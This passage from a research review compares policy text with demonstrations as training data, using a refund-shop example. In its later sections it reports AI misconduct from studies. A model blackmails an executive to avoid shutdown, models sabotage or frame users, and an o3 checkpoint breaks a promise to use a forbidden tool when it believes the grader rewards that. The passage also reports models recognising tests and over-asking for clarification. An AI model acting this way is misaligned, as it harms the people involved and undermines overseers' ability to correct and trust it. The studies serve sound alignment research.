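The second experiment used a task that doesn't need a chat model, which let Meinke and Evans compare models from 0.4 to 175 billion weights. Given a prompt such as "Teacher from Spain:", the models wrote a one-line profile that gave the teacher's gender first, then a name, an age and a sentence about the person. In half of the runs, about 80 percent of the European teachers in the 300 demonstrations were men and about 80 percent of the African teachers were women. The other half reversed this pattern. The 200 descriptions all stated, in different words, that almost all teachers in a particular country were women, or men, and the demonstrations never included that country. Because these descriptions state a fact about the world, the experiment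 is less like teaching a policy.

Each run had descriptions for two countries each in Europe, Africa and Asia, with one country on each continent steered towards women and the other towards men. Asian countries had no demonstrations, and in both Europe and Africa one country was steered in the same direction as the demonstrations. So only two of the six countries tested a conflict, although the average effect covers all six. When Meinke and Evans looked at the conflicting countries separately, the predictions still moved towards the descriptions, but the demonstrations had more influence.

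The table gives the average effects in nats. The first row is the main experiment, and the others are checks on whether the models were merely matching words.

| | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Test prompt names the capital city | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
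| Descriptions name only cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Descriptions avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| Profiles start with the name | – | – | – | – | 0.87 | – |

A model that switched completely from following the demonstrations to following the descriptions would go from 20 percent to about 90 percent, a shift of 3.6 nats. From the same 20 percent, the 175-billion-parameter model's shift of 0.52 nats would lead to 30 percent, and Llama-2 7B's shift of 1.46 nats would lead to 52 percent.

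Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, but the trend is weak. The largest GPT-3 has over 400 times as many weights as the smallest, but the effect of descriptions on it is less than twice as large. Llama-2 7B shows nearly three times the effect of the largest GPT-3, and a larger effect than Llama-2 13B. The model family, or perhaps the fine-tuning settings, mattered more than size here.

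### Was it only word matching?

A model could produce these shifts without understanding any of the descriptions. If "Italy" often appears near "female" in training, "Female" becomes more likely after "Teacher from Italy:". Meinke and Evans guarded against this from the start by writing half of the phrasings as denials of the opposite, such as "almost no teachers in Italy are men". They then ran the checks in the table.

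- They kept the trained models but asked about capitals, so the prompt said "Rome" where the descriptions had said "Italy".
- They trained new models on descriptions that named only large cities, then asked about the country. The country's figures don't strictly follow from those of its cities, but it's a reasonable guess.
- They replaced "male" and "female" in the descriptions with "men" and "women", so the words the model had to produce never appeared next to the country.
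- They moved the name to the front of the profile. The model now had to commit to a Marco or a Giulia before it wrote any gender. This check used 1,000 written profiles per country, where the others used the probability of the first word.

The effects are mostly smaller than in the main experiment but all positive, and Meinke and Evans report that nearly all are statistically significant. Matching identical words therefore can't fully explain them. Looser association is harder to rule out, because any language model closely associates "Rome" with "Italy" and "women" with "Female". Meinke and Evans changed the place names and the gender words one at a time, and changing them together would have been more convincing.

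The effects were similar in a third task, in which the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model wrote monthly weather reports. Descriptions of November and December as sunny or rainy shifted the predictions by 0.34 ± 0.17 nats. In a variant where the weather alternated between even and odd years, the descriptions had no measurable effect (−0.01 ± 0.22 nats over four runs).

### What the design can show

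The design isolates the causal effect of adding descriptions. Both models start from the same weights and see the same demonstrations, and the balanced steering removes general drift. The descriptions and demonstrations were mixed in one fine-tuning run, so neither had the advantage of coming last. But the descriptions are extra data, and the experiment had no arm trained on the same amount of unrelated text. Additional training of any kind could still change how strongly the model learns the demonstrated pattern, and so how far the descriptions can shift its behavior.

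The finding that demonstrations dominate is weaker, because the amounts of each kind of data were arbitrary. The medical experiment used 24 demonstrations and at least 400 descriptions, and a different ratio might have reversed the result. The demonstrations also had the same chat format as the test, and earlier training may have already inclined Llama-2 7B Chat to refuse medical questions.

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026), a Bayesian analysis of prompts, shows that no neutral ratio exists even in theory. How much an ideal reasoner should trust a description depends heavily on how likely it is to concern the right task. In one of the paper's regression problems, with five unknown numbers, a precise and fully reliable description is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that it describes a different task, it is worth fewer than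 five. Examples can restore its value by showing that it fits. Once the reasoner has seen 100 of them, the doubtful description is worth another 83 examples. A model that mostly ignores a description that contradicts its examples may therefore be behaving sensibly.

Meinke and Evans tried to supply evidence of this kind, but the models seem to have made little use of it. In some runs they added correct descriptions of items that did appear in the demonstrations, so that the model could learn that the descriptions were reliable. For the teachers, this raised the effect from 0.31 to 0.61 nats in the smallest GPT-3, but only from 0.52 to 0.64 in the largest. For the medical questions, the effect was 0.42 nats with the added descriptions and 0.58 without them, a difference well within the uncertainty.

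The other weakness is the outcome measure, because a developer can't tell from the shift alone whether it matters. Suppose refunds in Larkfield's demonstrations go to whatever card the customer names, its rule text includes clause 3, and the model trained on demonstrations alone would refund the kettle to the gift card 1 percent of the time. A shift of 0.58 nats means 18 correct refunds in 1,000 instead of 10. If the shop's software always takes the most probable reply, the shift changes no refunds. Getting from 1 percent to 50 percent takes 4.6 nats, but getting there from 40 percent takes only 0.4. Developers should therefore report the starting probability and the model's actions as well as the shift.

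### Later versions of the experiment

Baines and colleagues measured actions, and their documents and demonstrations conflicted much more directly. Meinke and Evans never showed the model refusing a question about the same body part that a description covered, whereas the dispatch demonstrations can contradict the documents on the same kind of case. In one arm, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew, and then on 8,192 demonstrations that all followed the charter. In test cases where the two policies differed, it chose the charter's crew 92 percent of the time and the cheapest crew 1 percent of the time. The control without those documents chose the charter's crew 98 percent of the time. The demonstrations probably had more influence because they came last, but even 164 conflicting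 demonstrations among the 8,192 greatly weakened the documents' effect.

Model size also mattered more than in 2023. When the demonstrations fitted both policies, Gemma 3 4B chose the charter's crew in 12 percent of conflict cases after training on 50 million tokens of charter documents, compared with 9 percent for its control. The figures were 65 and 22 percent for Gemma 3 12B, and 62 and 26 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The effect of size therefore looks more like a threshold than a steady trend, though each figure comes from a single training run.

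Descriptions can also help a model learn from demonstrations that agree with them. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, written as questions and answers. One chatbot, Axolotl, uses words beginning with vowels. They then trained the model in stages on replies with increasingly more of these words, without mentioning Axolotl. It learned to use such words more readily than a model that hadn't trained on the descriptions. The second model wasn't given other text to train on in their place, so some of the difference could come from the additional training.

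Meinke later supervised a design that deals with the extra-data problem by giving both models documents. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, wanted to know whether models do what they believe their grader rewards, even against the wishes of their developer. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers some behaviour and the developer opposes it, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The grader's and the developer's preferences took up equal numbers of tokens and documents, and the documents avoided showing any model acting on them. If R₁ is how often the first copy shows the behaviour and R₂ how often the second does, the effect is

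$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then can't finish its coding task without the tool. Højmark and colleagues tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership wants honesty. With the preferences swapped, it did so 9 percent of the time, a gap of 4.2 nats. For the early version the rates were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of about 0.75 nats. This is not much more than the effect on medical questions in 2023, but it amounts to 16 percentage points because the rates weren't close to 0 or 100 percent.

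The early version broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents, probably because all the documents discuss honesty and promises. If the researchers had compared only the first copy with the original model, they would have concluded that a model becomes more honest when it learns that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost. Comparing copies trained on opposite documents cancels the effect of what the documents have in common, as balanced steering did within a single model.

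This experiment contains no demonstrations, so it doesn't compare them with rule text. The method also worked reliably only after many rounds of adjustment to the documents and training, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could simply be due to a poor setup. But the design carries over easily to Larkfield. Both copies would train on the same refund demonstrations and on equally long rule text. One copy's text would include clause 3, and the other's would instead include a clause that lets the customer choose the card.

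## Experiments that measure how many examples one rule is worth

Researchers can also compare rule text and demonstrations that teach the same behaviour, by asking how many demonstrations it takes to match one rule. The answer is an exchange rate. To find it, they train copies of a model on increasing numbers of demonstrations and plot accuracy against that number, which gives a learning curve A(n). If a model trained on the rule reaches accuracy a, the rule is worth n* demonstrations, where

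$$A(n^*) = a$$

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, used this idea to measure how much it helps to put a classification task into words. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large in two ways. One added an untrained layer that picks a category. The other turned each example into a text with a blank, which the model filled with a word such as "yes" or "no". They averaged the horizontal distance between the two learning curves over the accuracies that both versions reached. The wording was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, but only 282 on RTE, a small set with a similar task. On WiC, a test of word meanings, it was worth −424, because the version with the added layer learned faster. The meaning of the answer words hardly mattered on MNLI, since the advantage was still about 3,400 examples when random first names replaced "yes" and "no".

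An exchange rate also depends on what else the model is learning. Puri, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?*, estimated that each extra rewording of a task's instructions was worth about 200 examples to BART-base, a small model. But this average covers very different results, such as 456 examples for a model trained on one task and 94 for a model trained on eight. In both studies the wording came with every example, so neither measured the value of training on a rule by itself.

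### Learning to use rules before meeting new ones

Cook and colleagues, whose *Programming by Backprop* defined the declarative and execution losses, measured how many examples one rule is worth. Their rules were short Python functions that turn one whole number into another. A script built 1,000 of them out of loops, conditions and arithmetic, each with an invented name. The function Blaankle, for example, doubles its input and returns the absolute value of the result.

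The main experiment used 100 training functions and 100 test functions. For each training function, the models saw the code and 30 worked examples. For each test function, they saw only the code, so the test functions were held-out rules. Each test question was a word problem that gave a function's name and an input but not its code. Untrained models scored zero because they could not infer what a function does from a made-up name such as "Blaankle".

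Cook and colleagues tried two orders of training. The one they call proactive teaches the model how rules relate to behaviour before it meets the new rules:

1. The model trains on the code of the 100 training functions, mixed with their 3,000 worked examples.
2. It trains on the code of the 100 test functions.

The retroactive order starts with all the rules and teaches the model to use them afterwards:

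1. The model trains on the code of all 200 functions.
2. It trains on the worked examples of the 100 training functions.

In the proactive order, training with either stage alone left accuracy on the test functions low or close to zero. With both stages, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, reached 37 percent. Cook and colleagues attribute this to stage 1 aligning the gradients of the two losses, so that a training step on new code also tends to improve the answers about it.

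Training in two stages mainly reduces the amount of repetition the model needs. When Cook and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the same material in one mixed stage, it did worse, but it approached the two-stage result as they added more copies of the test functions' code with varied text around it. They suggest that the early steps on code in the mixed run are wasted because the model hasn't yet learned how code relates to answers.

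The retroactive order is closer to what developers do when they put documents about a policy into midtraining and fine-tune on demonstrations later. In this order, the type of second-stage training mattered a lot. With supervised fine-tuning, the models memorized the worked examples first and generalized to the test functions only later. With reinforcement learning, they generalized sooner and reached higher accuracy. A policy experiment that follows documents with a short round of supervised fine-tuning could therefore underestimate how much the models learned from the documents.

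In a series of experiments with smaller Llama models, accuracy on functions seen only as code also rose with the number of different training functions that came with examples. The 8-billion-parameter model needed 100 such functions to do about as well as the 1-billion-parameter model did with 800.

### When the first stage pays for itself

To find how many examples a function's code is worth, Cook and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, after stage 1, on either the code of a new function or examples of that function. Training on the code did as well as training on up to 100 examples. This held both when the model wrote out its reasoning and when it answered directly, although direct answers were less accurate overall.

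Giving stage 1 to both arms makes the comparison fair, because each arm starts from the same weights and knows the format of the test. But the rate of 100 to 1 leaves out what stage 1 cost. If stage 1 uses S examples and each new rule then saves m examples, the number of new rules k has to satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{S}{m} = \frac{3{,}000}{100} = 30$$

before the method has saved anything. Thirty is the best case, since 100 is the top of the reported range. If each rule saved 20 examples, it would take 150 rules. Larkfield has eight clauses, so it would save at most 800 examples, and a stage 1 of this size would never pay off for the shop alone. It could pay off for a company that writes assistants for a hundred shops.

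This calculation may understate the value of rule text for two reasons. The stage-1 examples also teach the 100 training functions, which a developer might have wanted anyway. And a model that skipped stage 1 might need more than 100 examples to learn a new function, so each rule might save more examples than the comparison suggests. An arm trained on examples without stage 1 would show how many such a model needs.

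The number of examples is also an imperfect measure of cost. In this experiment, a script computed the answers and GPT-4o wrote the reasoning. Cook and colleagues spent just over $500 generating data and fine-tuning GPT-4o for the whole paper. When examples are this cheap, saving 100 of them is worth little. If a doctor has to write each one, the saving is large, but stage 1 is also expensive unless the model can learn the general skill from cheap examples in another field.

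The exchange rate also applies only at the accuracy the rule reached. In the main experiment, Qwen3-14B averaged 37 percent on functions it knew only from code. Matching that accuracy with 100 examples doesn't show that rule text could match 1,000 examples, or that it could ever reach the accuracy a shop needs. The models were also more reliable with the code in the prompt than after only training on it.

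### What the text adds when examples are skewed

Rule text can also cover cases that the examples miss, which a single figure for how many examples a rule is worth does not show. Cook and colleagues tested this with three invented ciphers, Alice, Bob and Kevin, all variants of well-known ones. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Examples on the web heavily favour certain shifts, especially 13, so Cook and colleagues wrote a set of examples with a similar imbalance.

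The researchers first trained GPT-4o on the code and worked examples of 500 programming problems from the website LeetCode. They then trained one copy on the skewed cipher examples, another on the ciphers' code, and a third on both. The copy trained on examples did well on common shifts and worse on others. The copy trained on code did about equally well on common and rare shifts, except for very small and very large ones. Those were easier for every copy because they move letters only a short way. The copy trained on both did best overall, though it also had more training data.

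Larkfield's demonstrations would have the same flaw if nearly all of them involved gift cards. A developer with skewed records of past refunds could therefore gain more from adding the rule text than from adding another hundred records with the same skew.

### Code, English and grammar

The rate of 100 to 1 comes from rules written as code, but most policies are written in ordinary language. Cook and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the functions in English, so Blaankle became a process that doubles a value and returns the absolute value of the result. The models learned less from these descriptions than from the code, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Since the English in this example was just as exact as the code, vagueness can't explain the whole gap. The models may have had more practice working through code. A developer could try rewriting a policy as pseudocode before training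 on it, which would be easy for Larkfield.

The method did work on rules that aren't programs. Cook and colleagues generated 200 artificial grammars, which set things like the order of subject, verb and object. They gave the models example sentences for half the grammars and only the rules for the other half. The models then had to write a sentence in a named grammar, and a parser checked it. After either proactive stage alone, the models did about as well as stringing words together at random. After both stages, they did far better, without writing out any reasoning. The retroactive order also worked, but less well.

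Real grammar books mix rules with examples, so it is hard to tell which of the two a model learns from. An earlier study, *Machine Translation from One Book*, found that language models could translate Kalamang, a newly documented language absent from their training data, with a grammar book in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split that book into its explanations and its parallel examples, which are Kalamang sentences, phrases and words with English translations. They put each part into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

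| In the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the book | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Parallel examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The grammar explanations doubled the score compared with an empty prompt. But Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of test words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations also contain Kalamang words. The whole book's lead over the parallel examples in the first column also shrank to 0.7 points when they laid out the book's parallel sentences more clearly, with notes on each part of a word. They concluded that the explanations gave no significant advantage for translation.

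These results all come from prompting. Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned models, but only on parallel sentences. After this training, NLLB, a small translation model, scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt, but only 28.6 into English. They didn't train any model on the book's explanations, so the study can't show what rule text does as training data.

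Later work gives a little evidence on that. According to *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), Marmonier and colleagues (2025) found that models can learn something about invented languages from descriptions of their grammar. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning helped greatly, but the models still generalized poorly to complicated grammar. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) describes another study in which models had trouble both finding and applying the right rule.

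The comparison with Larkfield is limited because translation depends heavily on vocabulary. Even a perfect account of Kalamang word order doesn't include the word for "dog", whereas Clause 3 contains nearly everything a model needs to decide the kettle case. Rule text is probably worth more examples when the rule contains most of the information the task requires.

### Using the rule to produce the training signal

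A developer can also use a rule during training without asking the model to write it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models*, tried this on a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. They used three tasks:

- In the arithmetic task, the model learned an invented operation, @@@, that adds two numbers and then adds 1.
- In the safety task, it had to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, even when a role-playing prompt told it to ignore its rules.
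- In the sentiment task, it had to be negative about the environmental policies of an invented President Bob and positive about his other policies.

They trained models on k examples in three ways. The first arm used only questions and answers, and the second added the rule to every training prompt. The third used what they call rule distillation, a form of context distillation. A teacher was first trained on the same k examples with the rule in the prompt. A student that didn't see the rule then learned to match the teacher's output probabilities and its hidden states, the numbers that each layer computes.

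The table gives accuracy on the safety and sentiment tasks, averaged over five runs, when the test prompt did not include the rule. The untrained model scored 49.5 percent on safety and 48.0 percent on sentiment.

| Task and training | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, examples only | 64.9 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Safety, rule in training prompts | 51.1 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 64.2 |
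| Safety, rule distillation | 74.6 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 82.4 |
| Sentiment, examples only | 54.4 | 62.8 | 72.7 | 70.3 |
| Sentiment, rule in training prompts | 48.0 | 48.8 | 48.7 | 49.4 |
| Sentiment, rule distillation | 63.2 | 68.3 | 79.2 | 78.2 |

On both tasks, rule distillation with eight examples did about as well as ordinary training with 16, so the rule was worth roughly eight examples. With 16 examples on the safety task, rule distillation scored higher than ordinary training did at any size in the table, so the exchange rate has no finite value within that range. This difference within one experiment is a good reason to publish whole learning curves instead of a single rate.

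The rule may not explain the whole result, since the student also learned from the teacher's output probabilities and hidden states, which contain far more information than a plain answer. On the arithmetic task, the student reached 97.4 percent after 32 examples, but only 28.2 percent when it matched the output probabilities without the hidden states. Yang and colleagues didn't test a student that learned from the hidden states of a teacher without the rule, so their results can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the extra information. They also didn't train any student on the wording of the rule.

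Demonstrations written with the policy attached can fail to teach a model to follow the policy without it. In the arm with the rule in its training prompts, after 32 examples of the sentiment task, the model scored 95.1 percent when the rule was in the test prompt and 48.7 percent when it was not, hardly better than before training. Because the training prompts included the rule, the model learned to apply it without having to store it.

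### Exact procedures and policies that need judgement

Business policies are closer to Larkfield than arithmetic functions are, and Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the rate for such policies. On their most deeply nested policies, Qwen3-32B completed 16 percent of tasks after training on policy material and 1,000 demonstrations. Interpolating between their results for demonstrations alone suggests that the model would have needed about 8,800 demonstrations to reach 16 percent without the material, so the material was worth nearly 8,000 demonstrations. The same calculation gives about 21,000 for Qwen2.5-32B. These figures come from single runs.

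But the policy material included 5,000 simulated scenarios that Liu and colleagues generated for each conditional rule, which can add up to 125,000 for one policy. So most of what replaced the demonstrations was more worked cases, though a model could produce them automatically. When they removed scenarios from the training data, Qwen3-32B scored 9 percent with 1,000 demonstrations, and the remaining material was worth about 2,700 demonstrations. That material still included more than rule text, so the rules alone might have been worth less.

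These policies are long and complicated, but they still have exact answers, unlike many real policies. Suppose clause 2 required "unused condition", as Amazon's policy does, instead of an intact seal, and a customer had filled the kettle once to check for leaks. The clause wouldn't settle whether the kettle counts as unused. A demonstration would settle it for that kettle, and a few dozen would show roughly what Larkfield counts as unused. For a policy like this, demonstrations contain information that is missing from the rule text.

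Vagueness doesn't always make a rule less valuable, though. The safety rule in Yang and colleagues' experiment doesn't define harm precisely, but adding it to the untrained model's prompt raised accuracy from 49.5 to 71 percent. The model could already recognize harmful requests fairly well, and the rule led it to use that ability. A rule like "be polite to angry customers" could likewise be worth many examples, because models have already learned what politeness looks like. "Be generous to loyal customers" would probably be worth fewer, because Larkfield has its own idea of who counts as loyal.

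None of these experiments varied how much judgement a rule requires while holding everything else constant. Larkfield could do this by training one model on the clause about the seal and another on the clause about unused condition, then comparing each with models trained on increasing numbers of demonstrations. For the unused-condition clause, which is vaguer, several people at the shop would have to decide the test cases independently, because their rate of disagreement limits the accuracy any model can reach.

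## Comparisons made while training Claude

Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should think and behave, and following it takes a lot of judgement. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on training models to follow it. Their overall impression is that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both works best. The evidence comes from four separate comparisons with different data and controls. None of them simply compares rule text with demonstrations, so they don't establish that rule text works better.

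The work began with Claude's failures in honeypot evaluations. In the best-known one, an AI assistant at a fictional company is about to be shut down and learns that it could prevent this by blackmailing an executive. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes two later evaluations, in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a serious crime. The percentages below are rates of such misconduct, so lower is better.

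### Good replies with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first trained on scenarios very similar to the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. The researchers sampled replies from the model and used a judge model to discard those in which the AI acted unethically, which left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its average misconduct on the three honeypots only from 22 to 15 percent. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning worked even less well.

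For another version of the dataset, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) while the model wrote its replies, then removed the instructions before training, a form of context distillation. The most successful instructions described an AI that opposes deception, argues openly against rules it finds unjust, and leaves the final decision to humans. With these instructions, the model discussed the ethics of the situation more, and training on its replies reduced misconduct to about 3 percent. The discussion appeared in the visible replies because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode.

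In Larkfield's terms, both versions show an assistant that refunds the kettle to the gift card, and one also includes the reason. So this experiment compares demonstrations with reasoned demonstrations. No model trained on documents about the constitution, so the result can't show that rule text beats demonstrations.

The comparison is a fairly well-matched test of reasons. Both versions used the same kind of scenario and the same starting model and evaluation, and the judge removed bad conduct from both. When Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, the results were similar, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap. But replies that discuss ethics are probably longer, so the number of trained tokens may still differ.

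The arms also differ in where their replies came from. The plain replies came from the model's ordinary behaviour, and training a model on its own replies teaches it little. If the filter accepts a share A of the replies y that the model writes, the average gradient over the accepted ones at the start of training is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p(y) \mid \text{accepted}\right] = \nabla \log A$$

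Training therefore only pushes the model towards passing the filter more often. If the model already passes almost every time on some kind of scenario, it has almost nothing left to learn from those transcripts, however many there are. Replies written under special instructions come from a different distribution, so the model has more to learn from them, including their tone and length as well as their ethics.

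One of the researchers' side experiments fits this account. They put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved replies and kept it there during training. The instruction makes misconduct more likely, so training on the good replies had more misconduct to correct and reduced it further than without it.

A better control would delete the reasons from the reasoned replies and leave the action and style unchanged. It would also deal with rule text leaking into the replies. One of the instructed replies includes the line "I am explicitly opposed to deception and must operate transparently within established rules", which closely follows the wording of the instructions. The plain reply that Kutasov and colleagues print also gives a reason, that sabotage would compromise the AI's integrity. Both datasets therefore contain ethical reasoning, but in different amounts.

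The 3 percent is also the best score among several sets of instructions. Kutasov and colleagues list seven that encourage good conduct, and the best-scoring set combines ideas from most of the others. Choosing a set by its score tends to make it look better than it is, so new honeypots might give a somewhat higher rate. This effect is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 15 and 3 percent.

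### Advice to people and near-copies of the test

The researchers built a dataset in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, because they didn't want to rely on near-copies of their own test. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid complains that a person has to approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10 percent of capacity. Attackers exploit the delay, and the engineer asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to name a number, because the decision needs people who know the grid. It suggests automating small, reversible steps and requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

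The results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over the three honeypots, were as follows.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies, filtered | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, best instructions | 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, best instructions, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies, with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. A model trained on the advice and given the blackmail scenario wrote out five options, rejected blackmail as manipulation, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. The careful weighing of options had carried over from conversations with users to a situation where the model itself had to act.

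The factor of 28 applies only at a misconduct rate of about 1 percent, which leaves little room for either dataset to do better. More importantly, the replies in the two datasets were produced differently. For the advice, Claude wrote a reply under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without this review and rewrite, misconduct was 19 percent, barely below the rate with no training. Without an earlier step, in which Claude improved the user's message, misconduct was 2 percent, within the margin of error of the full method.

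So advice alone did very little, and advice with rewritten replies did nearly everything. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the replies to the near-copies were only written under instructions. (Anthropic, in its shorter account, describes that step as rewriting, which blurs the difference.) To separate the two factors, an experimenter would need near-copies and advice, each with and without the rewriting step. The published results cover three of these four cases, at different sizes:

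- Near-copies without rewriting gave 3 percent, from 29 million tokens.
- Advice without rewriting gave 19 percent.
- Advice with rewriting gave 1 percent, from 3 million tokens.

The comparison does not include near-copies with rewritten replies. These might need as few tokens as the advice data did, in which case the smaller token count would be due to better replies and not to the choice of situation.

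Google DeepMind has had success with much the same method. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on single questions that call for difficult advice, with replies that a stronger model drafted and then refined. The model improved on all four safety tests, including two in which it acts as an agent and uses tools. The researchers thought the critique and rewriting stage was the most important one to get right, though this was an impression and not an ablation result.

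Their experience also shows that a model can learn more from written replies than the intended behavior. In an early attempt to teach "appropriate agency", the training examples showed the assistant asking for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Rewriting thousands of replies to be more thoughtful will probably make them more alike in other ways too, and any of those could affect a honeypot score.

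The stronger evidence for the advice dataset comes from a broader test, Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. An auditor model makes up situations for the model under test, plays the user and invents the results of its tool calls. Of the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best in the "misaligned behavior" category. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* defines this category, for a later version of the assessment, as including both cooperation with human misuse and harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative. Training on near-copies had removed most misconduct from the honeypots without improving the score on this broader test.

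That is good evidence against training on near-copies, but the broader assessment is closer to one dataset than the other. In the advice data, the user is tempted to break norms or get around oversight, which resembles the situations where a person tries to misuse the model. Separate scores for misuse and for actions the model takes on its own initiative would show whether the advantage holds for both.

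Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were both trained on the near-copies, show another danger of training close to a test. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice over about 52,000 honeypot prompts, but Anthropic also found it much more likely than earlier models to consider that it was being tested. Anthropic wrote that such suspicions "largely invalidated" the three honeypot scenarios for Haiku 4.5. The near-copies may have taught both models to recognize the test as well as to pass it. Comparing these released models with their predecessors can't confirm this, because they differ in many other ways. In a controlled comparison, researchers could count how often the model in each arm mentions a test.

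### The constitution as documents and as chat

The next comparison was the first to include rule text. Claude wrote several sets of documents about the constitution. Some described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, others how Claude tends to behave, and others what it prefers to do. Claude then made a chat version of each set by inventing a user question for each document and using the document, lightly reworded, as the answer. The researchers trained separate models on the documents and on the chats.

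A Larkfield document might be a staff memo about where gift-card refunds go. In the chat version, a user asks the assistant how it handles gift-card purchases, and the assistant replies with the contents of the memo. Both versions are rule text because neither shows the assistant handling a refund request. The experiment therefore compares two formats of rule text and does not test demonstrations.

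This comparison is much more closely matched than Brazilek and Tidmarsh's comparison of documents with question-and-answer pairs, in which the documents had 27 times as many trained tokens. Here the assistant's reply contains nearly the whole document, so the trained tokens should be about equal. Repeating the comparison with several kinds of document makes it less likely that one badly written set decided the result.

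Every set of documents beat its chat version at factual recall of the constitution and on a test for hallucination (made-up information). On open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour, the documents did only slightly better. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model may take in new facts better from documents because it learns most of its facts that way in pretraining, while chat training mostly teaches it how to use them. If the assistant in the training data confidently answers questions about text the model hasn't been trained on, the model may learn that assistants make things up. This would explain the hallucination scores well, but the researchers say they don't fully understand why documents work better.

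The result therefore favours documents for teaching a model what a policy says, though demonstrations may be better at getting the model to follow it. Google DeepMind compared documents about Gemini's intended traits with chat data in which the assistant showed those traits without naming them. This is closer to a comparison of rule text with demonstrations, although the documents also describe Gemini acting on its traits. The documents improved the model's ability to list the traits far more than the chat data did. The chat data improved results on every behavioural test and the documents improved results on most of them. Using both often helped more than using the chat data alone.

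Those researchers also spent many weeks on documents before they got a positive result, and several versions badly damaged the model's general abilities. They think it helped to start from a pretrained model, before any assistant training. Their account doesn't report equal budgets for the two kinds of data, so the difference in behaviour could partly reflect how much harder the documents were to get right.

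*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* has similar results. Training on conversations with liberal or conservative opinions changed how models performed on a separate task that measures gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, gig work or medical overdiagnosis changed the models' attitudes on closely related questions, but not their behaviour on other tasks. Since the conversations and documents covered different subjects, the format may not explain the difference. A political outlook could be more relevant to gender bias than an opinion about factory farms is to the tasks chosen to test it.

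### Constitution documents and stories

The remaining comparison measures what documents add when the later chat training stays the same. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation, and much of the pretraining text about AIs is science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in a scenario where the AI had a name other than Claude, though the rate was still fairly high when the AI was called Claude.

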